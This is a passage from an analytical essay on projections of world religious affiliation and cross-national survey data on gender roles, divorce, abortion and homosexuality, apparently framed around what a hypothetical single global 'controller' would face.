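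For the share to stay at 60%, only 624 of the 1,040 children can be religious as adults. That requires a net loss of 96 of the 720 who grew up religious, or 13%. The group stops growing as a share of society at that rate, and shrinks if more people leave. In general:

break-even net loss = 1 − (average fertility of the whole society ÷ fertility of the religious group)

Here the average fertility is 2.08, and 1 − 2.08/2.4 is again 13%.

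The break-even rate depends on the group's size. If 90% of the society were religious, a net loss of 3% per generation would stop the religious share from growing, because there would be few secular people to outgrow. If only 20% were religious, the group could lose up to 27% per generation before its share began to shrink. With a constant net loss of 20%, the religious share would eventually settle at 40%, whatever its starting point. It would fall towards zero only if the net loss were more than a third.

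The same formula can be applied roughly to real groups. World fertility averaged about 2.5 children per woman in 2010–2015, so the break-even loss was about 7% for Christians and 19% for Muslims. Christians had a net loss of nearly 12% and their share fell, while Muslims had almost no net loss and their share rose.

The religiously unaffiliated would need a net gain of about 47% per generation from switching to make up for their low fertility, but Pew found a gain of only 17%. If those rates held, their share of the world's population would eventually fall. Their share still rose between 2010 and 2020, because switching changes the numbers right away, while low fertility takes decades to shrink a population.

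### What Pew forecast in 2015, and what happened

*The Future of World Religions* (2015), Pew's first full set of projections, projected that Christians would make up 31.4% of the world's population in 2050, the same share as in 2010. The Muslim share would rise from 23.2% to 29.7%, and the religiously unaffiliated share would fall from 16.4% to 13.2%. If the same trends continued after 2050, Muslims and Christians would be about equal in number around 2070.

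Comparing that forecast with Pew's 2020 estimates overstates the growth of the unaffiliated. Their share seems to rise from 16.4% in 2010 to 24.2% in 2020, but only 0.9 points of that increase come from actual change. The other 6.9 points come from the revised 2010 baseline, mostly because of the new way of counting in China. The revision moved the Christian and Muslim shares by less than one point each.

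After allowing for the revision, the forecast for Muslims was about right so far. It implied an average increase of 1.6 points per decade, and the actual increase was slightly larger. The forecast did worse on people leaving Christianity. Christians lost almost two points in a decade instead of holding steady, and the unaffiliated gained when they should have been losing ground. The errors were largest where Christians have been leaving in great numbers:

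| Place | Unaffiliated in 2010 (revised) | Pew's 2015 forecast for 2050 | Pew's estimate for 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.5% | 26% | 29.7% |
| Europe | 18.7% | 23% | 25.3% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 7.8% | 9% | 11.9% |

All three had passed their 2050 forecasts by 2020. Pew also projected that eight countries would lose their Christian majorities by 2050. Five (Australia, France, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom) had done so by 2020.

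Pew's 2015 model assumed that people in the 70 countries with enough data would keep switching religious affiliation at recently observed rates. It projected that the unaffiliated would gain a net total of only 61 million people worldwide from switching over 40 years. In the United States alone, the number of unaffiliated people rose by about 50 million in ten years, although some were children born to unaffiliated mothers. Pew warned that it was describing what would happen if current trends continued.

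Projecting the recent decline forward could also be a mistake. Pew Research Center's surveys since 2020 suggest that the share of Americans who identify as Christian may have levelled off, at least for now. In Pew's 2022 scenarios, Christians could make up from 54% to 35% of the US population in 2070, depending on whether religious switching stopped, continued or sped up.

### The 2026 projections

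Pew released new projections for 2020 to 2070 on 18 November 2026. *The Future of World Religions Data Explorer* (2026) projects that Muslims will be the largest religious group by 2035. There would then be 2.57 billion Muslims and 2.52 billion Christians, according to ABC News' *Muslims are projected to outnumber Christians by 2035* (2026). By 2070, there would be more than 3.6 billion Muslims and just under 3 billion Christians. Muslims could then make up 36% of the world's population, according to Religion Unplugged's *Muslims Projected To Outnumber Christians Worldwide By 2035*.

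Muslims are now projected to outnumber Christians about 35 years earlier than in the 2015 forecast. Recent trends already pointed to an earlier date. Christians outnumbered Muslims by roughly 475 million in 2010 and by 250 million in 2020. If the gap kept closing at that pace, it would disappear in the early 2030s.

Fertility is still the main reason. In 2020–2025, Muslim women averaged 3.1 children, Christian women 2.5 and all other women 1.6. Pew's figures don't make clear whether Muslim fertility has been falling. Its estimate for 2010–2015 was also 3.1, but its 2025 study put the figure for 2015–2020 at 2.9, as Middle East Eye reported. The rate may have dipped and then recovered, or the difference may come from changes in the underlying data.

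Pew expects the number of religiously unaffiliated people to decline, mostly because China's population is shrinking. Even if the number stayed at 1.9 billion, world population growth of 29% would reduce their share from 24% to about 19% by 2070, so the projected share must be lower. In the United States, the unaffiliated would rise from 30% to 41% of the population, while Christians would fall from 64% to 48% (Walker 2026, *Islam will overtake Christianity as world's largest religion by 2035*). In Canada, the unaffiliated would outnumber Christians. Many rich countries could therefore become more secular while the world as a whole becomes more religious, at least by affiliation.

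The projections matter less for a controller who takes power soon, because the world's religious make-up in 2035 will probably still resemble that of 2020, with a somewhat larger Muslim share and a somewhat smaller Christian one. The figures for 2070 are much less certain, since they depend on the choices of people not yet born. A controller who lasted that long could also change the figures by encouraging births, restricting migration, or making it easier or harder to leave a religion.

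### The dispute over the long run

The political scientist Eric Kaufmann argued in *Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth?* (2010) that the higher fertility of religious people will eventually outweigh losses to secularization. Religious people in developed countries tend to have more children than secular people, and the strictest groups have the most. Kaufmann's examples include ultra-Orthodox Jews and the Amish, who have very large families and succeed in keeping their children in the community. Moderate believers may continue to leave religion, but in Kaufmann's view strict religious groups keep growing, while secular societies have too few children to replace themselves.

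While such groups are small, they can lose many of their children and still grow as a share of the population. Suppose women in a group that makes up 2% of a country have six children each, and everyone else has two. By the formula above, the group could lose up to 65% of its children in every generation without its share falling. If it lost only 10%, its share would more than double each generation while it remained small.

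Those conditions might not last. A community that makes up 2% of the population can run its own schools and marry within itself, but at 40% it would need its members to work as doctors, soldiers and engineers alongside everyone else, which might make leaving easier or large families harder to afford. But a group that large might also have the votes to change the schools and laws to suit itself.

In *The Three Stages of Religious Decline Around the World* (*Nature Communications*, 2025), Jörg Stolz, a sociologist of religion at the University of Lausanne, and colleagues propose that religion declines from one generation to the next in a regular order. People first attend services less often, then religion becomes less important to them, and only later do they stop identifying with it. They compared younger and older adults in 111 countries and territories. In countries early in the process,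 many of them in Africa, the generations differ mainly in attendance. In countries in the middle, they differ on all three measures. In countries late in the process, mostly in Europe, attendance and importance are already low among older people too, so the generations differ most in affiliation.

If Stolz and colleagues are right, affiliation is the last measure to fall, and projections based on it will miss the early signs of decline. A country where nearly everyone still calls themselves Christian or Muslim could already be several decades into the process. Pew's 2015 model extended past rates of religious switching and deliberately did not assume that economic development makes people leave religion. The 2026 projections also assume that recent patterns continue, so they would overstate the future number of believers in Africa if African countries followed Europe's path. Conrad Hackett,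 a lead author of Pew's projections, also co-wrote the three-stage paper, which gives a reason why recent patterns might not continue.

If a single survey finds that young adults are less religious than older ones, the country isn't necessarily becoming less religious, because people may become more religious as they age. Surveys repeated over decades can distinguish the effect of age from change between generations, but they are scarce in the poorer countries where the answer matters most.

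It is also unclear whether every country will follow the same path. Richer countries tend to have lower rates of religious affiliation, but rates remain high in India, Nepal, Israel and many Muslim-majority countries, which are at different levels of development. In former communist countries, some people returned to religion once the state stopped suppressing it. The theory has the least support in Muslim-majority countries, where affiliation is often nearly universal and leaving openly can be dangerous. It might hold there too, but a population could also stop at the second stage and keep its religious identity indefinitely.

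Falling fertility in religious countries affects the two arguments differently. Kaufmann's depends more on the ratio of religious to secular fertility than on the level of either. Suppose that, in the society that is 60% religious, religious fertility fell from 2.4 to 1.8 while secular fertility stayed at 1.6. The break-even loss would drop from 13% to about 4%, and even modest switching would then reduce the religious share. But if secular fertility also fell by a quarter, to 1.2, the break-even loss would still be 13%. A general decline in births therefore doesn't refute Kaufmann's argument, but a decline concentrated among religious people would weaken it considerably, except for strict groups that resisted the decline.

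According to Stolz and colleagues, lower fertility in religious countries would remove much of what has kept the world's religious share high while individual countries secularised. Falling fertility and secularisation may also share causes, since education and economic security tend to go along with smaller families and less religion. However, lower fertility would slow secularisation in one respect. In their model, secularisation depends on less religious generations replacing more religious ones, and each new generation makes up less of the population where families are small.

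The past decade partly supports each side. People left Christianity faster than Pew had forecast, as the three-stage model predicts. But even with updated data on religious switching, Pew now projects that religious people will make up a larger share of the world's population in 2070 than in 2020. My own calculation from the formula above would be no more reliable than either, since nobody knows how many Nigerians or Pakistanis born in 2050 will leave their parents' religion.

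### Why a count of believers doesn't predict moral views

Even accurate forecasts of religious affiliation are a poor guide to what people will think of abortion or same-sex marriage, because members of the same religion differ greatly on such questions from country to country. Where those members live is also changing. In the early 1900s, two-thirds of Christians lived in Europe and about 1% in sub-Saharan Africa. By 2020, 22% lived in Europe and 31% in sub-Saharan Africa, and Pew projects that the sub-Saharan share will reach 54% by 2070. People in mostly Christian Kenya object to homosexuality far more often than Germans do, so the average Christian could become more conservative about sex even if nobody changed their mind.

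The religiously unaffiliated are just as mixed in their views on sexual norms. Most of them are Chinese, and the World Values Survey found around the turn of the century that the Chinese were nearly as opposed to homosexuality as Iranians. A shrinking Chinese population would therefore reduce the number of unaffiliated people without necessarily reducing support for sexual freedom.

People's views can also change while their affiliation stays the same. If attendance at services and the importance people give religion fall before affiliation does, many people will still call themselves Catholic or Muslim long after they have stopped taking moral guidance from their clergy. A secular controller that counted them all as devout would overestimate how many people its rule would offend, and a religious controller that did so would overestimate its support.

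## Differences over women's roles, marriage and children

The same person may hold egalitarian views on some questions about gender roles and traditional views on others. Someone may be happy to vote for a woman but think a wife should obey her husband, or support women's careers but consider divorce wrong. This may be why Palikot and colleagues found countries fairly similar on gender when they averaged many questions, while Saucier and colleagues found larger differences over who should be in charge of a family.

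### Obedience at home and leadership outside it

The polling company Ipsos surveyed 23,268 adults in 29 countries in late December 2025 and early January 2026. In *International Women's Day 2026* (2026), 20% agreed that "a wife should always obey her husband" and 57% disagreed. According to *Mind the Gaps* (2026), Ipsos used its online panel almost everywhere. In poorer countries, people who join such panels are probably more urban and better educated than the population as a whole, so support for traditional roles in countries such as Indonesia and South Africa may be higher than these figures suggest.

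The best figures on which qualities adults value in children come from the World Values Survey and its European partner, which asked adults to choose up to five especially important ones from a list of 11. King's College London's *Parenting priorities* (2023) compares the answers from 24 countries, collected between 2017 and 2022. The table combines these two sources with Pew's 2025 question on divorce, and uses the United States as the middle country because Americans fall between the extremes on every question.

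| View | Highest | United States | Lowest | Spread (points) | Between-country share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious faith is especially important for children to learn | 82% (Egypt) | 32% | 1% (China) | 25 | 30% |
| A wife should always obey her husband | 66% (Indonesia) | 23% | 4% (Sweden) | 16 | 16% |
| Getting a divorce is morally unacceptable | 65% (India) | 23% | 4% (Sweden) | 16 | 16% |
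| A husband should have the final word on important decisions at home | 67% (Indonesia) | 25% | 7% (Belgium, Netherlands) | 15 | 14% |
| Obedience is especially important for children to learn | 58% (Nigeria) | 21% | 3% (Japan) | 16 | 13% |
| Things would work better with more women in responsible positions in government and companies | 76% (Thailand) | 63% | 47% (Japan, Poland, South Korea) | 7 | 2% |

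*Spreads and between-country shares are the author's own calculations, counting every country equally. The three surveys covered different countries, so small differences between rows mean little.*

Countries differ about as much over a wife's obedience as over divorce, and much less than they differ over homosexuality in Pew's data. Most of the difference over obedience comes from four countries. In Indonesia, Malaysia, India and South Africa, 46% to 66% of respondents agree that a wife should obey her husband, while none of the other 25 countries exceeds 29%. Without those four, the between-country share drops from 16% to 4%. But Ipsos surveyed no Arab country and only one in sub-Saharan Africa, and including more countries from those regions could easily raise the share.

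People who want obedient children do not necessarily want obedient wives. In Mexico, 57% chose obedience as an important quality in children, but only 16% thought a wife should always obey. In Indonesia, the figures were 32% and 66%. The limit of five qualities in the question about children may partly explain this, since a parent who leaves obedience out may still expect it. Hard work divides countries slightly more than obedience does, with a between-country share of 15%. Only 8% of Swedes chose it, though it seems unlikely that so few approve of hard work.

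Countries differ more over religious faith than over the other qualities for children that King's College London compared. More than seven in ten people in Egypt, Indonesia and Nigeria chose it, against one in ten or fewer in China, Japan, South Korea and much of western Europe. A majority chose good manners in all 24 countries, from 52% in the United States to 96% in Egypt. If a controller set one school curriculum for the whole world, it would offend few parents by teaching manners but a great many by either including or leaving out religion.

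Views on women in leadership have little relation to views on marriage. Indonesians were the most likely to think a wife should obey her husband, yet 71% of them wanted more women in responsible positions, compared with 55% of Swedes. People can evidently accept a woman's authority in a ministry or a company but not in her own marriage. The figures don't show that Indonesia is more egalitarian at work than Sweden, because Swedes already have many women in senior posts and may see less need for more.

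### The UNDP index and its 90%

Women's leadership appears much less popular when surveys ask whether men are *better* leaders. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) used that question in its Gender Social Norms Index, which combines seven items from the World Values Survey. UNDP's *Breaking Down Gender Biases* (2023) covers 80 countries and territories with 85% of the world's people, using the latest answers available for each from 2010 to 2022.

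| Item | Answers UNDP counts as a bias | People with the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Men make better political leaders than women | Agree or strongly agree | 49% |
| Equal rights for women are essential to democracy | 0 to 7, where 10 means essential | 27% |
| University matters more for men than for women | Agree or strongly agree | 28% |
| Men should have more right to a job than women | Agree | 46% |
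| Men make better business executives than women | Agree or strongly agree | 43% |
| Whether a man may justifiably beat his wife | 2 to 10, where 1 means never | 25% |
| Whether abortion is justifiable | 1, meaning never | 58% |

Close to 90% of people have at least one of these biases. Even in the countries with the least bias, more than a quarter of people do.

One biased answer is enough to count a person as biased because UNDP regards every such norm as potentially harmful by itself. A voter who would never choose a woman for president limits women's opportunities even if he wants his daughters to go to university, and averaging his seven answers would hide that. The drawback is that the share of people with at least one bias rises quickly as items are added. No more than 58% of people hold any single bias in the table, but if the seven answers were unrelated, about 97% would have at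 least one. The actual figure is lower because the same people tend to give several biased answers.

UNDP also calculates a stricter version, which counts only people with at least two biases. Since 18% of people have exactly one, the stricter figure is about 71%, which is still a large majority but well below the roughly nine in ten who have at least one. Neither figure shows much about which norms people hold.

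The abortion question contributes more to UNDP's measure of bias against women than any other item. A woman who runs a company, supports equal rights and believes abortion is killing would count as biased. UNDP treats the question as a measure of support for reproductive rights, but someone who thinks a fetus has a right to life would reject that description. Calling the woman's answer a bias is a moral judgment. The label is much less controversial for the question on wife-beating, where UNDP counts every answer except "never" as biased.

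The separate items are more useful than the total for thinking about a future run by a single controller. Nearly half of people favour men for political leadership and for jobs, so rules giving women equal access to both would go against a widespread view. Fewer people, 28%, think university matters more for men, though Afghanistan's rulers have barred women from it.

The index has changed slowly. In the 38 countries with data from both 2010–2014 and 2017–2022, the share of people with at least one bias fell from 86.9% to 84.6%. It fell by 3.0 percentage points among men and 1.5 among women. The share with no bias grew in 27 of those countries, most in Germany, and shrank most in Chile and South Korea. These figures could miss a good deal of change, because a person who dropped from six biases to one would still count as having at least one.

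### Norms that look stronger than they are

People follow norms partly because they think others support them. A man who would be happy for his wife to take a job may still discourage her if he expects the neighbours to disapprove. If the neighbours expect him to disapprove as well, the norm can survive after most people have privately stopped believing in it.

To see how common such mistakes are, Bursztyn, Cappelen and colleagues (2023), in *How Are Gender Norms Perceived?*, used the Gallup World Poll to survey 66,214 people in 60 countries between September 2020 and February 2021. The samples were nationally representative, and interviews took place by phone except in India and Pakistan, where they were in person. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of two topics. For the first, interviewers asked people whether they agreed that "women should have the freedom to work outside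 of the home", then asked them to guess how many out of 100 random men in the country would agree, and how many out of 100 random women.

| Women's freedom to work (average of 60 countries) | Actual support | Average underestimate (points) | Implied guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 91.3% | 20.6 | About 71% |
| Women | 94.4% | 13.1 | About 81% |
| Men | 88.2% | 28.6 | About 60% |

In every country surveyed, a majority of both men and women supported women's freedom to work. Support was lowest in Pakistan (61%) and Indonesia (66%), and nearly universal in the Netherlands and the United States. On average, people in every country underestimated this support. The gap was largest in Tanzania, at 33 percentage points. In Brazil, people underestimated men's support by 46 points. In a 2024 draft, Bursztyn and colleagues reported that more than 80% of men in Tanzania and Turkey supported women's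 freedom to work, but people believed that most men opposed it.

Part of the pattern arises because almost any wrong guess will be too low where nearly everyone agrees. Consistent with this, the underestimate was smallest in Indonesia, where support was among the lowest. But Norwegians also made fairly small errors, although their support was close to unanimous, so there must be other causes. Bursztyn and colleagues attribute most of the pattern to people overestimating how common minority views are and exaggerating the difference between men and women.

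The researchers found little sign that respondents had hidden their opposition. If they had, the guesses might be right and the reported support too high. Answers didn't depend on whether the interviewer was a man or a woman. People also made almost the same guesses about how many others "will say that they agree" as about how many "will truly agree", which suggests that they didn't expect much pretence.

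Some norms may therefore be easier to change than they look. Bursztyn and colleagues found that women were more likely to be employed where people supported women working, and also where people believed that others supported it. These are correlations, and seeing more women at work could lead people to think that support is more common. The researchers also cite an earlier experiment in Saudi Arabia as evidence that correcting mistaken beliefs about others' views can change behaviour. A controller that let women work everywhere would have majority support in all 60 countries, even if many people there expected an outcry.

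This reasoning works less well for other norms. A person can support women's freedom to work and still think that men should come first when jobs are scarce. The same study also measured support for governments and companies giving women priority when hiring for leadership positions. Support ranged from 28% in the Czech Republic to 94% in India and was generally lowest in the countries with the most gender equality. People in many of those countries overestimated support, by 20 points in Poland, so people don't always assume that others are more traditional than they really are.

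Ipsos asked a similar pair of questions about whether a wife should obey her husband. In Turkey, 51% disagreed and 29% agreed, but 41% thought that more of their compatriots agreed than disagreed, while 32% thought the opposite. Turkish opinion is less traditional than many Turks suppose. In Indonesia, 68% thought that more people agreed than disagreed, and they were right. Telling Indonesians what their compatriots think would be more likely to strengthen that norm than to weaken it.

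### Divorce in Kenya and India

Views on marriage can also change quickly, and in different directions in different countries. In 2013, 59% of Kenyans told Pew that divorce was morally unacceptable, but by 2025 the share had fallen to 30%. In India, it rose from 53% in the winter of 2013–14 to 65% in 2025.

Kenya is closer to the general pattern. Evans and colleagues compared 22 countries that Pew surveyed in both periods, and in half of them people had become less likely to call divorce wrong. Disapproval fell by about ten percentage points in Indonesia and Mexico. In Nigeria it fell from 61% to 55%, but Nigeria and India were the only countries in the 2025 survey where most people called divorce wrong. Differences over divorce and children's obedience go back to the first values surveys in 1981.

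The changes in Kenya and India are too large to be sampling error, but two surveys can't show whether opinion moved steadily or jumped after a particular event. Changes this large make it risky to treat a country's present view as permanent. If a controller had permanently set each country's divorce law in 2013 to match public opinion there, most Kenyans would have disagreed with theirs by 2025.

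### The people a norm binds

According to Pew Research Center, the rise in India came largely from women. Where a divorced woman risks losing her income, home or standing, she may see a norm against divorce as protection against being abandoned. Whatever the reason, some women believe in traditional marriage norms themselves rather than just putting up with them.

Men and women disagree about women's work much more in some countries than in others. In Algeria, 85% of women and 54% of men told Bursztyn and colleagues that women should be free to work. In Jordan the figures were 89% and 58%. An average of roughly 70% for either country describes neither sex well, and it gives men's opinions as much weight as women's on a question about women's freedom. In 34 of the 60 countries, the gap was less than five points. Women did not all support this freedom either, and in Pakistan only 68% of them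 did.

Women also gave slightly fewer biased answers than men in UNDP's data. About 55% of women and 65% of men had at least one of the two economic biases, which concern jobs and business executives. Rich and fairly equal countries have wide gaps too. In Sweden, 67% of women and 43% of men told Ipsos that things would work better with more women in responsible positions. That 24-point gap is more than three times the spread between countries on the same question.

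Young men gave the most traditional answers about marriage in the Ipsos survey. King's College London's *Almost a third of Gen Z men agree a wife should obey* (2026) reports that 31% of men born from about 1997 onwards thought a wife should always obey her husband, compared with 13% of men born in the two decades after the Second World War. Among women of the same generations, the figures were 18% and 6%. This is surprising because older people are usually more conservative in Pew's surveys on drinking, gambling and homosexuality.

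The result may not mean that young men are turning against equality in every country, because it is an average over 29 countries. A disproportionate share of young respondents may come from countries with young populations, such as Indonesia and India, where agreement is high at any age. Older Indonesians who answer online surveys are also likely to be an unusual group. Still, the figures do not support the idea that traditional views of marriage will disappear as older generations die.

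The surveys asked only adults whether children should learn obedience or religious faith, so even a country where nearly every parent agrees may contain many children who would rather be raised differently. A controller who left all such decisions to parents would satisfy most of the adults surveyed, but the surveys don't show whether children would be satisfied too.

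## Differences over abortion and homosexuality

Abortion and homosexuality divided countries more than any of the other seven behaviours in Pew's 2025 survey. Countries where many people object to one usually also have many people who object to the other. The correlation between the two sets of national figures is 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match (author's calculation).

Countries differ strongly on a question when the causes of people's opinions vary more between countries than within them, and when people tend to adopt the views of those around them. Both conditions seem to hold for abortion and homosexuality. Religion, wealth and family traditions differ greatly between countries, and they often push opinion on these issues in the same direction.

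Latin America is the main exception. In Brazil, 73% of people call abortion morally unacceptable, but only 28% say the same of homosexuality. The gap is more than 30 points in Mexico and Argentina too. In Turkey, more people object to homosexuality (80%) than to abortion (51%). People who believe that a fetus is a person think abortion has a victim, whereas objections to homosexuality more often rest on a rule about sex or family. The same explanation may therefore not account for both attitudes.

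### Immoral, unaccepted or illegal

A person can think an act is immoral without wanting society to reject those who do it, and can want society to reject them without wanting the act banned. Pew has asked about all three judgments, though not in the same survey.

*The Global Divide on Homosexuality Persists* (Poushter and Kent, 2020) reports a 2019 Pew survey that asked 38,426 people in 34 countries whether society should accept homosexuality. Across the countries, a median of 52% said it should and 38% said it should not. The share in favour ranged from 94% in Sweden to 7% in Nigeria. *Support for legal abortion is widespread in many places, especially in Europe* (Pew Research Center, 2024) gives the latest comparable figures on abortion law, covering 27 places. Across these, a median of 66% said abortion should be legal in all or most cases and 30% said it should be illegal.

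| Country | Homosexuality is immoral (2025) | Society should not accept homosexuality (2019) | Abortion is immoral (2025) | Abortion should be illegal in all or most cases (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 96% | 91% | 86% | 91% |
| Indonesia | 93% | 80% | 93% | 82% |
| Kenya | 80% | 83% | 81% | 88% |
| Israel | 47% | 45% | 40% | 42% |
| Poland | 28% | 42% | 32% | 36% |
| Brazil | 28% | 23% | 73% | 70% |

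In Indonesia, moral disapproval of abortion was the most common judgment, as one might expect, since it requires the least of other people. In Kenya, Nigeria and Poland, however, more people wanted abortion to be illegal than called it immoral in a later survey. Opinion may have changed between the surveys, and one in five Poles told Pew that the morality of abortion depends on the situation.

Poles were also more likely to say that society should not accept homosexuality than to call it immoral. Americans were more likely to call it wrong (39% in 2025) than to say society should not accept it (21% in 2019). Part of the reason may be that "accept" can mean either approve or put up with. An American who thinks homosexuality is a sin may still consider it none of society's business, while a Pole with no moral objection may dislike seeing customs change.

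In some countries, many people evidently consider abortion wrong but still want it to be legal. In India, 59% supported legal abortion in 2023 and 67% called abortion immoral in 2025. These shares add up to 126%, so if neither changed much in between, at least 26% of Indians hold both views. ABC News' *Largest gap between Democrats and Republicans on abortion legality* (2026) reports 60% support for legal abortion in the United States, which makes the minimum there 7%.

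"Legal in all or most cases" also doesn't specify which circumstances or time limits people accept. *Globally, 3 in 5 citizens say abortion should be legal* reports a 2022 Ipsos survey of 20,523 adults in 27 countries. On average, about four in five would allow an abortion if the pregnancy threatened the woman's life or health, and three in four if it resulted from rape. For any woman who wanted one, 62% would allow it in the first six weeks, 45% in the first 14 and 27% in the first 20. A controller would therefore offend many self-described opponents of abortion if it banned all abortions, and many self-described supporters if it set no time limit.

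Pew Research Center's *How people around the world view same-sex marriage* puts support for legal same-sex marriage at 92% in Sweden and 2% in Nigeria. Opposing same-sex marriage is very different from wanting to imprison people for gay sex, and neither Pew nor Ipsos asked in these surveys whether gay sex should be a crime. Their closest questions were about marriage and discrimination.

Protection from discrimination is much more popular. Ipsos' *LGBT+ Pride Report 2026* (2026) surveyed 19,019 adults in 26 countries. On average, 75% agreed that employers, landlords and businesses should not be free to discriminate against lesbian, gay and bisexual people. Even in Turkey, where only 16% supported same-sex marriage, 51% agreed. The online sample may be more liberal than Turkey as a whole, but many Turks who object to homosexuality apparently don't want gay people to lose their jobs or homes.

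Support was lower when the question mentioned laws. In South Korea, 59% agreed that gay people should have protection from discrimination, but only 31% supported laws against it. Support was also lower for more visible behaviour. Across 23 of the countries, 49% supported LGBT people being open about their orientation or identity with everyone, and 37% supported their kissing or holding hands in public. Some people may dislike any couple kissing in public, but the difference suggests that a controller could win more support for protecting gay people than for making homosexuality an ordinary part of public life.

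In South Africa, legal protection came before public acceptance. The constitution already prohibited discrimination on grounds of sexual orientation when Pew Research Center (2013) found that 61% of South Africans thought society should not accept homosexuality. By 2019 the share had fallen to 38%. The law may have helped to change people's minds, but acceptance also rose in countries without such protection.

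### One religion, many opinions

Members of the same religion can differ widely between countries in their views of abortion. Evans and colleagues found that 7% of Christians in Sweden called abortion morally unacceptable, compared with 40% in Spain and majorities in every African and Latin American country surveyed. Among Muslims, the share was 93% in Indonesia and about a third in Israel.

People with no religion also differ. The figures below for the United States and three European countries come from *Moral attitudes vary starkly between Christians across the world, survey reveals* (2026), an article in the British Catholic weekly The Tablet that used Pew's data.

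| Country | Christians who call abortion immoral | Unaffiliated people who call abortion immoral | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 7% | 2% | 5 |
| France | 13% | 6% | 7 |
| United Kingdom | 27% | 11% | 16 |
| United States | 59% | 23% | 36 |

The share of Christians who call abortion wrong differs by 52 points between the United States and Sweden, a larger gap than the one between American Christians and Americans without a religion. Unaffiliated Americans are more likely than Swedish or French Christians to call abortion wrong, and in Brazil and South Africa most unaffiliated people say it is wrong.

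47% of Americans and 5% of Swedes call abortion immoral, a gap of 42 points. If every American answered as unaffiliated Americans do now, the American figure would drop to 23%, still 18 points above Sweden's. By this reckoning, religious affiliation accounts for at most 24 of the 42 points.

Only about a third of Israeli Muslims called abortion immoral in 2025, but in 2023 just 23% said it should be legal in all or most cases, compared with 56% of Jewish Israelis. The answers on legality suggest that Israeli Muslims are not especially liberal about abortion, although they are much more divided over its morality than Indonesian Muslims.

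Differences within one religion in one country can be just as large. In Israel, 89% of secular Jews support legal abortion, against 12% of Jews who are ultra-Orthodox or call themselves religious. In the United States, 59% of Protestants call homosexuality wrong, against 34% of Catholics. In Nigeria, however, religion makes almost no difference to views of homosexuality. Poushter and Kent found that 6% of Christians and 8% of Muslims there thought society should accept it.

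These results suggest that religious affiliation alone does not explain the gap between countries. How religious people are may matter more than which religion they belong to.

### How much religion matters to people

Amy Adamczyk, a sociologist at John Jay College of Criminal Justice, tested that possibility for her book *Fetal Positions* (2025). She analysed answers from more than 200,000 people in 88 countries over three waves of the World Values Survey, and interviewed 40 people in China and the United States. She summarised the results in *Religious Influence and Abortion Disapproval Around the Globe*, published by the Institute for Family Studies.

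Adamczyk found that whether someone was Christian, Muslim, Hindu, Buddhist or Jewish had only a modest effect on their view of abortion. How important religion was to the person mattered far more, and predicted disapproval better than age, sex, income or education. She suggests that devout people hear more teaching against abortion and have close ties to fellow believers whose respect they want to keep. They may also not know that a friend has had an abortion, because women in devout communities have reason to keep quiet about it.

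Attitudes to abortion depended about as much on the country as on the person. Adamczyk compared people who were equally religious and similar in age, sex and education, and found that those in more religious countries disapproved of abortion more. The importance of religion in a country predicted disapproval better than its wealth, schooling, gender equality or political system. Sociologists call a country's influence on individual attitudes a *contextual effect*. It would help to explain why countries differ so much over abortion, because it makes people in the same country more alike than their own beliefs would and so widens the gaps between national averages.

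In Poushter and Kent's figures, very religious Swedes are more accepting of homosexuality than less religious Turks, Bulgarians and Lithuanians. In Sweden, 73% of people who consider religion very important think society should accept homosexuality. Among people who do not consider religion very important, only 45% agree in Turkey, 34% in Bulgaria and 31% in Lithuania.

People in countries with large Catholic populations also disapproved of abortion more, even if they were not Catholic themselves, while being Catholic made little difference to an individual's view. Adamczyk attributes this to the Church's influence on politics and national identity, as in Poland. That could explain why Latin Americans object to abortion so much more than to homosexuality, though the Church teaches against both.

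India is the hardest case to explain by religiosity. Pew found that 94% of Indians considered religion important, yet most supported legal abortion. In Nigeria, 99% considered religion important and 8% supported legal abortion. But in 2022 Ipsos listed India as one of only four countries where opponents of legal abortion outnumbered supporters. Pew interviewed Indians face to face and Ipsos questioned them online, which may partly explain the difference, so it is unclear whether India is a real exception.

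### Wealth, security and the need for births

People in richer countries are generally more accepting of homosexuality. In Pew's 2019 data, the correlation between acceptance and income per person across 34 countries was 0.71, so income could statistically account for about half of the variation between them. But there are large exceptions. In the Philippines 73% favoured acceptance, compared with 44% in South Korea, which is several times richer. Americans were richer than most western Europeans but less accepting.

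Inglehart offered a theory of why wealth should matter. For most of history, so many children died young that a society needed a high birth rate to survive. He argued that this favoured norms that confined women to motherhood and condemned divorce, abortion, homosexuality and other behaviour that might reduce births. Once people could expect their children to live and had little fear of hunger or violence, these norms lost their purpose. He called their replacements *individual-choice norms*, because they leave decisions about sex, marriage and children to the person concerned.

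*Cultural Change, Slow and Fast* (Inglehart, Ponarin and Inglehart, 2017) tested this theory on surveys from 80 countries between 1981 and 2014 and found that norms on gender equality, divorce, abortion and homosexuality had changed along a different path from other values. Results such as same-sex marriage came some 40 to 50 years after widespread security reached the West following the Second World War. People form many of their values when young, so a society changes mainly as younger generations replace older ones. But the paper argues that change speeds up at a tipping point, once most people accept homosexuality, because the wish to fit in, which had held change back, then pushes the remaining opponents to accept it too.

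South Korea fits the predicted delay. It became rich only within the lifetime of its older citizens, and in 2019, 79% of South Koreans under 30 favoured accepting homosexuality, against 23% of those aged 50 and over. This was the widest gap in the survey, followed by Japan's, at 92% against 56%. The United States fits the idea of a tipping point, because acceptance rose from 49% in 2007 to 72% in 2019. Too few older Americans died in those 12 years to account for the rise, so many people must have changed their minds.

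Contraception fits this explanation less well. If the old norms existed to encourage births, disapproval of contraceptives should be falling along with disapproval of abortion and homosexuality. Evans and colleagues found that disapproval of homosexuality and abortion had fallen in several countries since 2013, but changes in views on contraceptives were mixed. This isn't decisive, since few people in most countries disapproved of contraceptives to begin with.

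The long delay also makes the theory hard to refute. A defender can say that any rich but conservative country hasn't been secure for long enough. The Philippines is a more serious problem, because the theory doesn't predict wide acceptance of homosexuality in a fairly poor country where fertility was high until recently.

Adamczyk's finding that religion predicts views of abortion better than wealth does is compatible with Inglehart's explanation. If security makes people less religious, and less religious people are more tolerant of abortion, then security is the deeper cause. A statistical model that holds religiosity constant would then understate the effect of wealth. To separate the two explanations, researchers need countries that are rich and religious or poor and secular, and there are few of either.

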